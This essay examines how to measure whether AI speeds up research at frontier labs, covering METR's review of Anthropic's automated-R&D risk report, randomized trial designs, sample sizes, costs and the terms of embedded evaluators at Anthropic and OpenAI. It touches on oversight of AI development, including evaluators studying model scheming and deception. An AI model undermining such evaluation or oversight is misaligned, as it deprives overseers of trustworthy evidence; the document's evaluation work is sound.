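METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so that answer couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

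Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five but did not question the others in the same way. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. METR worried that people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

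One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the risk level that the results would help to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned that people might be bad at answering such questions, given how wrong its own trial participants had been.

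METR's broadest objection, which would apply even if every answer had been correct, is that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Research could then move much faster even though AI had not replaced the researchers.

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a key field of research.

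METR shared two versions of its review with Anthropic on April 27, 2026. METR recommends the first, which assesses the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. METR wrote the second in anticipation of two corrections by Anthropic, which would disclose the missing response and clarify that the question had specified only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. Both versions include the other criticisms. At least one copy of the report on Anthropic's website still has the original wording, though it may be an old file.

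Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review, because it and METR were still testing the process. Anthropic did not use this right or remove anything from the review, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### Is Anthropic's research twice as fast?

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covers events up to July 15 and directly addresses acceleration. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's threshold, which is met when automated research doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI sped it up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks its research is significantly faster because Claude writes most of its code, but not yet twice as fast. The company also acknowledges that its clearest tests no longer register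 improvements in its models.

One piece of evidence is Anthropic's index of how capable its models are. According to thezvi, the company's Opus models are on the trend set by earlier progress, and its Mythos models are several months ahead of it. Anthropic doesn't believe that AI caused the Mythos jump, and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes its reasons in the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research methods, though it gave more detail to outside reviewers. Still, these are people's own judgements of how much AI helped them.

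thezvi finds it hard to square such a steady line with AI already speeding up research. A possible explanation is that progress is getting harder, so that AI's help only keeps the company on its old trend. In that case, the index would look the same whether AI was making no difference or was compensating for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

Anthropic also uses a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An internal model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, whose score is lower because Anthropic had removed the problems it could solve reliably. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is more like real work than most benchmarks, but it tests whether AI could replace researchers and doesn't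 measure how much AI already speeds them up.

METR's own assessment of Anthropic in October gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, which includes values above and below the threshold.

### What a trial would add

The companies have detailed records of work with AI, but have had to get the other half of each comparison from somewhere else.

| Figure | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|
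| 1.5, 2 and 4 times the productivity or output (Anthropic's staff) | Their own estimates |
| 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value (METR's survey) | Respondents' own estimates |
| 8 and 45 times the code (Anthropic) | Records from 2024, when much else at the company was different |
| Code made 52 times as fast (Anthropic's test) | The starting code, plus an estimate of a skilled person's time on the same task |
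| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | None |
| Less than twice the pace of progress (Anthropic) | Partly the earlier trend in its models' capabilities |

A randomized trial would measure the speedup and make survey answers and code counts more useful. Researchers could answer Anthropic's March question before taking part, and the company could then compare their answers with the measured result. If they said 4 and the trial found 2, the company could reasonably cut the estimates from its next few surveys of similar staff roughly in half, though it would need to check again as the tools changed. It could also use the trial to learn how much of a speedup a doubling of code represents.

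A trial of individual researchers could not directly test Anthropic's claim that AI progress is less than twice as fast, but it could considerably change the estimate of that speedup. Under Ryan Greenblatt's conversion, a twofold gain in researchers' speed makes AI progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a fourfold gain makes it about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold.

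## How would a trial of frontier company researchers have to be designed?

The most workable design would give a company's researchers research tasks lasting up to a day each. They would do some with the newest AI, some with last year's and a few with none, and experts would grade the work without knowing which AI, if any, the researcher had used. With about 80 participants, this trial could probably distinguish a speedup factor of 2 from one of 1.5. It could not distinguish 2 from 1.8, and it would miss much of what makes a months-long project succeed or fail.

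Much of the practical advice on such trials comes from people who have run them. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had approached. The interviewees' studies were most often about biology and had a median of 110 participants. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so their advice needs some adapting for trials of frontier company researchers.

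### Tasks, weeks, people or teams

METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, which gives the most precise estimate for a small group. Everyone works under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But participants know in advance that tasks will be randomized, and when METR repeated the study, they withheld tasks and left some of the no-AI ones unfinished.

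The order of tasks can also bias the result. Developers in the early-2025 trial chose their own order, and Becker and colleagues note that doing the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, would have made AI look slower. Drawing the order at random prevents this. Using a coin toss to decide whether each task allows AI can also leave one group with harder tasks, as it did in that trial. Becker and colleagues tried a more balanced method on 25 early tasks, but dropped it because each developer's list was too short. Trial staff who had the full list in advance could pair tasks of similar forecast length and toss a coin to decide which task in each pair allows AI.

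A trial could also randomize days or weeks, so that a researcher has AI for everything in some periods and for nothing in others. This suits people who run several agents at once, because the trial can count everything they produce in a period. The drawback is carry-over, where work in one period affects the next. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of work in a week without AI and 20 with it. If tools built in an AI week add 3 units to the following no-AI week, the measured factor is 20/13, or about 1.5, instead of 2. If the researcher instead leaves 2 units until AI is back and works late to fit them in, the factor is 22/8, or 2.75. Ignoring the first day or two of each period reduces the effect of unfinished work, but tools built with AI stay useful for longer.

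Randomizing people avoids most of this, since each person has the same AI throughout. But METR expects more refusals under this design, and the estimate is less precise. Randomizing people also allows spillover, where one person's AI affects a colleague who is supposed to work without it. The colleague might use code that AI wrote or ask someone whose agent has the answer. If AI doubles its users' speed and spillover makes the control group 1.25 times as fast, the measured speedup is only 1.6 times. Spillover can also inflate the estimate, if researchers with AI send their colleagues so much code to review that the control group falls behind on its own work.

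*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises dealing with spillover by choosing a unit of randomization that matches how people interact. In a research company, that usually means whole teams. A team trial would also detect gains and bottlenecks, such as slow review, that a trial of individuals misses. But even a large company has few teams that do comparable work.

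One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using phased releases. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so they could choose at random who gets it first. At a frontier company, randomly chosen teams could receive a new internal model a few weeks before the others.

### No AI, last year's AI or less AI

Comparing AI with no AI answers the question most people have in mind, but researchers are least willing to take part in that comparison. "No AI" is also ambiguous because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, a control group always has some technology. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, and search engines now use AI to answer questions. The trial therefore has to list exactly what the control group may use.

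If the trial uses last year's model as the control, nobody has to give up AI, so more staff should agree to join and fewer should hold back tasks. But the trial then measures only how much the newest model adds to last year's. If a task takes six hours without AI, three with last year's model and two with the newest, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.5 times, while the full speedup from AI is 3 times.

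Multiplying the 1.5 by a factor of 2 from an earlier trial would recover the full figure if both trials covered similar people and tasks. The errors also combine, so if each factor could be off by 20%, the product could be off by nearly 30%, and each additional factor adds more error. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each comparison with a recent baseline shows a modest change and nobody notices how large the total has become.

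Using an older model as the control, instead of no AI, also lets a trial hide the models' names, though experienced users would probably guess. People may work differently because of what they expect from AI, and no trial can hide whether they have it. Participants would need practice with the older model. Someone used to handing an agent a whole day's work might give last year's model tasks it cannot finish, which would exaggerate the newest model's advantage.

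A capped budget is the easiest control to run. Everyone uses the newest model, but the trial randomly assigns each researcher either a spending cap of, say, $60 a day or no cap. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 a day in August 2026, so a $60 cap would sharply reduce typical use. But capped researchers would spend the $60 on the tasks where AI helps most, and might keep most of the benefit. The trial would measure how much heavy use adds to light use, which may be little even if AI speeds up research a great deal overall.

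Whatever the control, both groups should have the same computing power for their experiments. Otherwise, the group with better AI might launch more experiments and get further partly because it used more chips.

### Researchers' own work or set tasks

Researchers' own work is the most realistic material, which is why METR's trials used developers' own tasks. But some developers in both trials withheld some tasks. Trial staff could instead draw tasks from a team's existing project plan, so that participants did not choose which ones to include. Participants could still put off an assigned task without saying so, so the analysis has to include every task drawn, finished or not.

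Assigning tasks removes that choice and lets several people do the same task under different conditions. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, two or three of the five participants attempted each reproduction task, in a random order to limit the effect of learning. They all gave the agent the same prompt, and the agent had to ask for help after two or three failed attempts to get past an obstacle. This makes the conditions easy to compare, but it tests only one way of using AI. Researchers at a frontier company have their own tools and habits, which may account for much of their speed.

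Chan and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI propose including a group in which AI works alone, alongside groups of people with and without AI. Fixed rules would set out how people and AI work together, such as whether a person can only review the AI's output or can also take over part of the task. If people with AI outperform AI alone, people still add something. The gap suggests that human oversight is improving the results if the person mainly checks the AI's work, but it isn't evidence about oversight if the two divide up the task.

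The AI-only group becomes more valuable as AI improves. Once AI alone does a task as well as a person with AI, the person's time on it could fall to almost nothing, making a speedup factor for that person much less useful. Adding this group also takes little extra work where human results already exist.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the set tasks in their proposal would be artificial in the same ways as benchmarks. The size of the gap would depend on how expert the people are, and human performance is hard to reproduce, so results from different years may not be comparable. The choice of tasks can also decide the outcome, because people and AI together tend to do best on long, ambiguous problems, while AI alone does best on well-defined work that it can split up. A trial with only one kind of task would give a skewed result, and most existing tests lean towards software engineering.

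Set tasks make blind grading possible. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), a study of an AI workspace for researchers, seven PhD researchers in AI worked in three stages: forming an idea, running and analysing an experiment, and writing up. They had three weeks beforehand to get used to the tool. Raters who did not know the condition scored each stage separately, judging ideas partly on novelty and feasibility, and experiments on set-up, analysis and interpretation. This is a sensible model for grading research, but the study's comparison is weak because it relies on participants' memories of their work without AI.

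Graders may recognise AI's writing style. A trial can check for this by asking them to guess which work was done with AI access. If they guess much better than chance, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI.

### Time, quality or number of experiments

The choice of outcome can change a trial's result a great deal. In METR's survey of technical workers, for example, there was a gap between AI's reported effect on the speed of work and its reported effect on the value of that work.

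A trial that measures time needs a fixed stopping point. The slowest participant in *Echoes of AI* took about 13 hours, but reported that the code passed its test after two to four hours of work on the chosen solution and that the rest of the time went into improving it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, found that some studies measure task time directly and others ask people how fast they felt. As a result, even closely related studies can often be compared only on whether AI helped, not on how much.

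A trial can instead fix the time and grade what people achieve. This avoids unfinished tasks, since everyone stops after the same number of hours. But if one group scores 70 and the other 80, readers can't tell how much faster the second group was. METR's November pilot addressed this by tracking progress throughout the session and finding when one group reached the point where the other ended. For research tasks, graders could do the same by scoring versions of the work saved during the session.

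The number of experiments completed is easy to count, but it is a poor main outcome because AI makes pointless experiments easier to run too. It is worth recording alongside a blind judgement of whether each experiment answered its intended question.

### Parallel agents and long projects

When agents run in parallel, timing each task separately can make a speedup look like a slowdown. Suppose five tasks would take two hours each without AI, or ten hours in total. A researcher gives all five to agents at once, checks on them in turn and finishes everything in three hours, a speedup factor of 3.3. If each task was open for the whole three hours, the separate times would add up to 15 hours, five more than without AI.

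To fix this, a trial should time the whole batch and record both the hours a person actively worked and the time from start to finish. If an agent runs overnight, a person may work for one hour on a batch that takes 16. Active hours measure the labour saved, while the time from start to finish measures how soon the result is available for the next step.

For ordinary work, a trial could adapt Epoch AI's method of having language models estimate how long each finished change would have taken by hand. Adding up those hours for each person and week would account for work done in parallel. Errors in the estimates would matter less than they did for Epoch AI, because a randomized trial compares two groups, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. But if AI-written code is wordier and the models overestimate how long wordy code takes to write, the errors won't cancel out.

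Projects that last months are harder to study because the AI in the trial is out of date by the time they finish. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out during one randomized trial in biology. It proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model.

A trial can also break long projects into stages. Participants would receive the records of a real, completed project up to some point and do the next stage. The organizers would then have to combine the results into an estimate for the whole project. If forming ideas took 30% of a project before AI, coding 40% and analysis 30%, and AI makes these stages 1.2, 4 and 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 0.3/1.2 + 0.4/4 + 0.3/1.5 = 0.55 of the old time, so it is 1.8 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the stages don't affect one another, but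 a poor idea accepted early can waste months of coding.

### Changing models, faded skills and leaky control groups

AI can change during a trial even when nobody announces a new model. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study found that the same model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but the result no longer applies to any single model. The company can prevent this by freezing the model, its instructions and its tools until the trial ends. A frontier company can do this far more easily than an outside researcher because it runs the model itself.

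People's skill with AI varies too. The interviewee from an AI company expected complete novices to gain little at first and perhaps much more after six months of learning. Others recommended measuring skill beforehand, splitting skilled users evenly between the groups and offering training.

At a frontier company, the greater worry may be that researchers who have relied on agents for a year have become slower without them. A comparison with no-AI work would then measure how much speed the company would lose if it lost AI now, which could be well above what it gained by adopting AI. A few days of practice without AI might not fully restore the researchers' old skills.

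Participants also sometimes use AI when they have been told not to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers used AI on about 6% of the no-AI tasks that METR checked. That rate would hardly affect the measurement of a large speedup, but it could be higher among people who now depend on AI. If participants secretly used AI on 15% of the control tasks and got its full benefit, the trial would measure a speedup factor of 1.8 when the true factor was 2. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring, restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and an amnesty for people who admit to breaking the rules. The company could also switch off participants' AI accounts during no-AI sessions, but they could still use AI on their phones.

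### How many tasks and people?

The size of a trial depends on how much task times vary and on how small a difference it has to detect. A standard formula gives the number of tasks in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much task times vary, and *d* is the difference that the trial has to detect. Both are measured in natural logarithms of task time. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With logarithms, halving a ten-minute task counts the same as halving a ten-hour one, and a single 13-hour task doesn't outweigh all the others.

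With *s* = 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. A trial then needs about 33 tasks per group to detect a doubling of speed (*d* = ln 2 = 0.69), and about 1,400 per group to tell a speedup of 1.8 times from one of 2 times (*d* = ln(2/1.8) = 0.105). The second *d* is 6.6 times smaller, and because the formula squares it, the trial needs 43 times as many tasks.

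METR's public data suggest that *s* can be lower. The confidence interval in the early-2025 trial, from 2% to 39% more time with AI, implies a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.079 on the log scale. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses almost the same figure, 0.080. With 136 AI tasks and 110 no-AI tasks, *s* × √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.079, so *s* is about 0.62.

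METR got it that low partly by adjusting for developers' forecasts. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6. If that also holds on the log scale, a trial without forecasts would need about 50% more tasks. The final column of the table uses a stricter standard that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new causal claims. It allows a 0.5% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%, so 2.81 replaces 1.96.

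| Factors to tell apart | Tasks per group, *s* = 1 | Tasks per group, *s* = 0.62 | *s* = 0.62, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from 1 (no speedup) | 33 | 13 | 22 |
| 2 from 1.5 | 190 | 73 | 120 |
| 2 from 1.8 | 1,400 | 540 | 920 |

Research tasks may vary more than software maintenance, so a pilot should measure *s* before anyone fixes the size of the trial.

The formula also treats every task as independent, but ten tasks by one person are less informative than ten tasks by ten people. Reinhart (2025) makes this point about METR's data, in which 246 tasks came from 16 developers, in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, and suggests a model that allows for differences between developers.

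How much this matters depends on whether the trial randomizes tasks or people. If it randomizes people, all of a fast person's tasks fall in the same group and make that group look faster. The number of tasks needed then grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of tasks per person and *r* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With ten tasks per person and *r* = 0.3, this factor is 3.7. Distinguishing a speedup of 2 from one of 1.8 would then take about 2,000 tasks per group instead of 540, or about 200 people per group.

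Randomly assigning each person's tasks to be done with or without AI cancels out differences in people's general speed, but AI still helps some people more than others. If the average speedup is 2x and about two-thirds of people fall between 1.5x and 2.7x, a trial would need at least 64 people to distinguish an average of 2x from 1.8x, even if each person did an unlimited number of tasks.

A trial that compares whole teams is harder still. If team output has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, a trial with ten teams in each group could detect an increase in output by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Distinguishing a factor of 2 from a factor of 1.8 would take more than 200 teams in each group.

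Using logarithms can overstate how much total time AI saves when it speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI makes half of them ten times as fast but has no effect on the other half. The log method gives a speedup of √10, or about 3.2, but 100 hours of work would still take 55, a speedup of about 1.8. Such uneven effects are likely in research, so the trial should also report the change in total time, and its staff should say before it starts which figure is the main result.

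### A possible protocol

The following plan combines set tasks with a smaller test on real work.

1. Trial staff draw 80 people at random from the company's researchers, with fixed shares for each research area and for heavy and light users of AI.
2. The company freezes its newest internal model and the best model its staff had a year earlier, along with their tools. Participants practise with the older model and without AI.
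3. Independent experts prepare 40 tasks from completed projects, such as finding out why a training run failed, choosing the next experiment or spotting the flaw in a result. Each should take a typical researcher about four hours without AI, and they decide in advance what counts as a good enough answer.
4. Each participant does one task a week for six weeks, with a limit of eight hours. Chance decides the order of three sessions with the newest model, two with the older one and one without AI. Nobody gets the same task twice, and across the trial each task comes up six times with the newest model, four times with the older one and twice without AI.
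5. Participants can run as many agents as they like, but have the same computing power for experiments in every session. The system saves their work every 15 minutes. Blind graders later find the earliest version that was good enough, which gives both the time from start to finish and the hours actively worked.
6. When the next internal model is ready, chance decides which ten of 20 comparable teams get it four weeks early. A blind panel then compares the teams' progress.
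7. Trial staff publish the plan for analysing the data before the first session, and an outside analyst repeats the analysis afterwards.

Researchers would give up AI for one day in six, which is much less to ask of them than giving it up for half their work. Of the 480 sessions, 240 would use the newest model, 160 the older one and 80 no AI. If *s* is 0.62 and people differ as much as in the example above, the interval would be about 1.7 to 2.4 for a true factor of 2 over no AI, and about 1.3 to 1.7 for a true factor of 1.5 over the older model. Around one in eight no-AI sessions would reach the time limit without a good enough answer, and the analysis would have to count those as taking at least eight hours.

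The design's weakest point is that it uses 40 short tasks to represent research that lasts months. In each task, someone else has already chosen the question, and a good answer is possible within a day. If such work is half of a researcher's job, and AI doubles its speed but doesn't help with the other half, the researcher is only 1.33 times as fast overall. The team test is meant to catch this kind of error, but with 20 teams it would probably miss any speedup below about 1.65 times, and one new model may well add less than that.

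## Could a government institute run the trial inside a frontier company?

A government institute could probably run the trial inside a frontier company, but only with the company's cooperation and on wider terms than Anthropic or OpenAI has publicly offered so far. The UK's AISI has run one randomized trial of AI and commissioned another. If 80 of a company's 1,000 researchers took part, the company would lose the equivalent of less than one working day for each of the 1,000. Control is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine internal evidence but have not let them decide which researchers work with which AI. Both companies can also withhold from the public some of what the evaluators learn.

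### Trials that governments have run

For its workplace pilot, AISI recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It designed four tasks that were based on activities common to many jobs and required no specialist knowledge. It randomly assigned participants to tasks and randomly chose who could use a leading language model from early 2025.

People with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. Together, these gains imply that they took roughly a fifth less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78), but the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. AISI called the results preliminary because of the small sample.

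| Task | Effect of AI on score | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a process | 22% higher | None detected |
| Drafting and specifying technical parts | 23% higher | None detected |
| Planning and prioritising work | None detected | None detected |
| Explaining information to others | None detected | 42% less |

Planning was the only open-ended task, so it was the most like research. AI systems graded all the answers, and AISI had people grade a sample as a check. The two sets of grades agreed less closely on planning than on the other tasks. A trial of researchers would consist largely of open-ended work, so AISI could not simply reuse this grading method.

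The cyberattack trial that AISI commissioned from RAND used tasks closer to specialist work. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest worked without AI. They attempted three "attack chains", each the full series of steps in a cyberattack. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and RAND generally found no statistically significant effect on completion. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

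Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant either. A trial of researchers could also be inconclusive if its tasks were so hard that few people finished them.

Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A frontier company could prevent these refusals in a trial of its own staff because it controls the model's safeguards.

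RAND published its results in May 2026, about eight months after the trial began. In that time, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in the trial, to Mythos Preview. If an institute took as long to report on a frontier company, it would be describing tools that the company's researchers no longer used.

CAISI has less of a public record with such trials. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how to define and measure AI-driven productivity among the field's open questions. They also ask which repeatable experiments could show whether AI helps people with physical tasks such as laboratory biology.

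AISI can get a trial designed, recruit hundreds of people and report results unfavourable to AI, but it has relied on partners for much of the skill. The Institute for the Future of Work and Educate Ventures helped design the workplace tasks, and RAND carried out the cyber trial.

Neither trial tested whether AISI could work with people like frontier researchers. A Prolific participant who drops out is easy to replace and has no employer who cares about the result. A frontier company has a limited number of researchers, who know what a high or low speedup would mean for the company and may own shares in it. They also depend on AI agents for their daily work, and much of what they know is secret.

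### What a trial would cost

The best public figures come from a biology trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. One of the trial's organisers describes it in an article for METR. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet while they did basic laboratory work for eight weeks. AI seemed to help with some steps but had no significant effect on how many people completed all three core tasks.

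The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of full-time work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the trial could start. Most of these costs are fixed, so adding another AI model would be cheap. The METR article names AI safety institutes among the bodies that could run such trials, and argues that skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations, are scarcer than money. That seems right for CAISI, at least if Congress gave it the $84 million a year that IFP proposes, since $1.9 million is about 2% of that.

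The article also warns that trials on teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. A frontier company already employs such experts, which would solve part of the recruitment problem, but it would lose their work while they took part in the trial.

The protocol in the previous section, in which 80 researchers each do six sessions of up to eight hours, can be used to estimate that loss roughly. Suppose each researcher also needs two days of practice with the older model and without AI, and that preparing each of the 40 tasks takes a researcher two days.

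| Use of researchers' time | Working days |
|---|---|
| 480 sessions, at most eight hours each | 480 |
| Practice, two days for each of 80 people | 160 |
| Preparing 40 tasks, two days each | 80 |
| Total | 720 |

At 240 working days a year, 720 days is three years of one researcher's work. The lost time would cost the company $3 million if a researcher's salary is $1 million a year, or $15 million if it is $5 million. Both salaries are assumptions, and a researcher's work should be worth more to the company than the salary. Still, for a company with 1,000 researchers, the lost time is 0.3% of a year's research labour.

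AI use would add little. At the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses, the 400 sessions with AI would cost $240,000.

The company loses most of the 720 days because the tasks come from completed projects, so it already has the answers. If researchers did their current work instead, the company would lose only the extra output they would have produced with the newest AI. Suppose the newest AI doubles their speed compared with no AI and makes them 1.5 times as fast as the older model does. The company would then lose half the output from the 80 days without AI and a third from the 160 days with the older model, for a total of about 93 days instead of 480. But researchers could again withhold or postpone tasks, which spoiled METR's repeat.

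The test on whole teams would also lose the company some work, because ten teams would get a new model four weeks late. If each team has eight people and the model would have made them 10% more productive, the loss is about 160 person-days. The company would lose nothing if it had already planned to release the model in stages.

### The terms at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had started working in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require it to redact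 certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or relying on it for money or operations. A government institute would have little trouble meeting the financial conditions, but it would still need the company's permission for access.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is an example of such terms in use. It ran from August 12 to October 29, so most of it took place before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use, mostly for analysing data.

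*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and received more access from Anthropic than it had expected. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measures of training, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

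Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. In a randomized trial, a company with the same freedom could stop the no-AI sessions after seeing that they were going badly.

Anthropic's redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed, in general terms, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

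Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### The terms at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

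Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

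OpenAI can see Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will be able to use at least one model that exists only inside the company, but cannot publish results about such models. The safety committee will get the full report. Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

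Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may need that right, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding.

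Contact with employees is restricted too. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

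In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations and welcomes the scheme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

A trial could not run on these terms. An institute would have to invite researchers at random, including people the company would not have picked, and give some of them a worse tool for a day. It would need the records of every session, including the failed ones. It would also have to be free to publish a result about an internal model, because a company's researchers often use its newest model before anyone else can. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI would forbid publishing such a result. Anthropic's terms look more promising, since METR could publish its central estimate despite the redactions.

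OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in September as one of seven principles. Waiting makes sense for a security flaw, but a company can't fix a speedup factor, and a long delay would only make it out of date.

### Proposals to put government staff inside companies

IFP wants Congress to let CAISI post staff in frontier companies, so that the government knows about the companies' major research projects, internal use of AI and risk management. IFP would also raise CAISI's staff to 184 and have it sign contracts directly with the companies to support priority research and security work. Such a contract could pay for a trial and compensate the company for lost time, although IFP doesn't suggest this use.

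The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and put government evaluators inside AI companies by law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Other bills focus on reporting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. A company would need a way to measure acceleration to know when it had to report, and a trial could provide one.

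IFP found that US law requires companies to disclose very little of the information relevant to automated research, so for now a trial would depend on a company volunteering. Even an evaluator with a legal right to enter the building would have no obvious power to make a researcher work without AI for a day.

### Getting free consent

Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer to take part, particularly if the chief executive has publicly promised to cooperate. They may also worry that a manager will see how slowly they work without AI. An institute could reduce both problems by sending the invitations itself and not telling the company who refused or how each person performed. Participants should be able to leave at any point without giving a reason.

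But the easier it is to refuse, the more the sample can differ from the rest of the staff. Suppose an institute invites 100 researchers. The 60 who accept are 1.8 times as fast with AI, and the 40 who refuse would have been three times as fast. The average speedup for all 100, calculated on the log scale, is about 2.2, but the trial measures 1.8.

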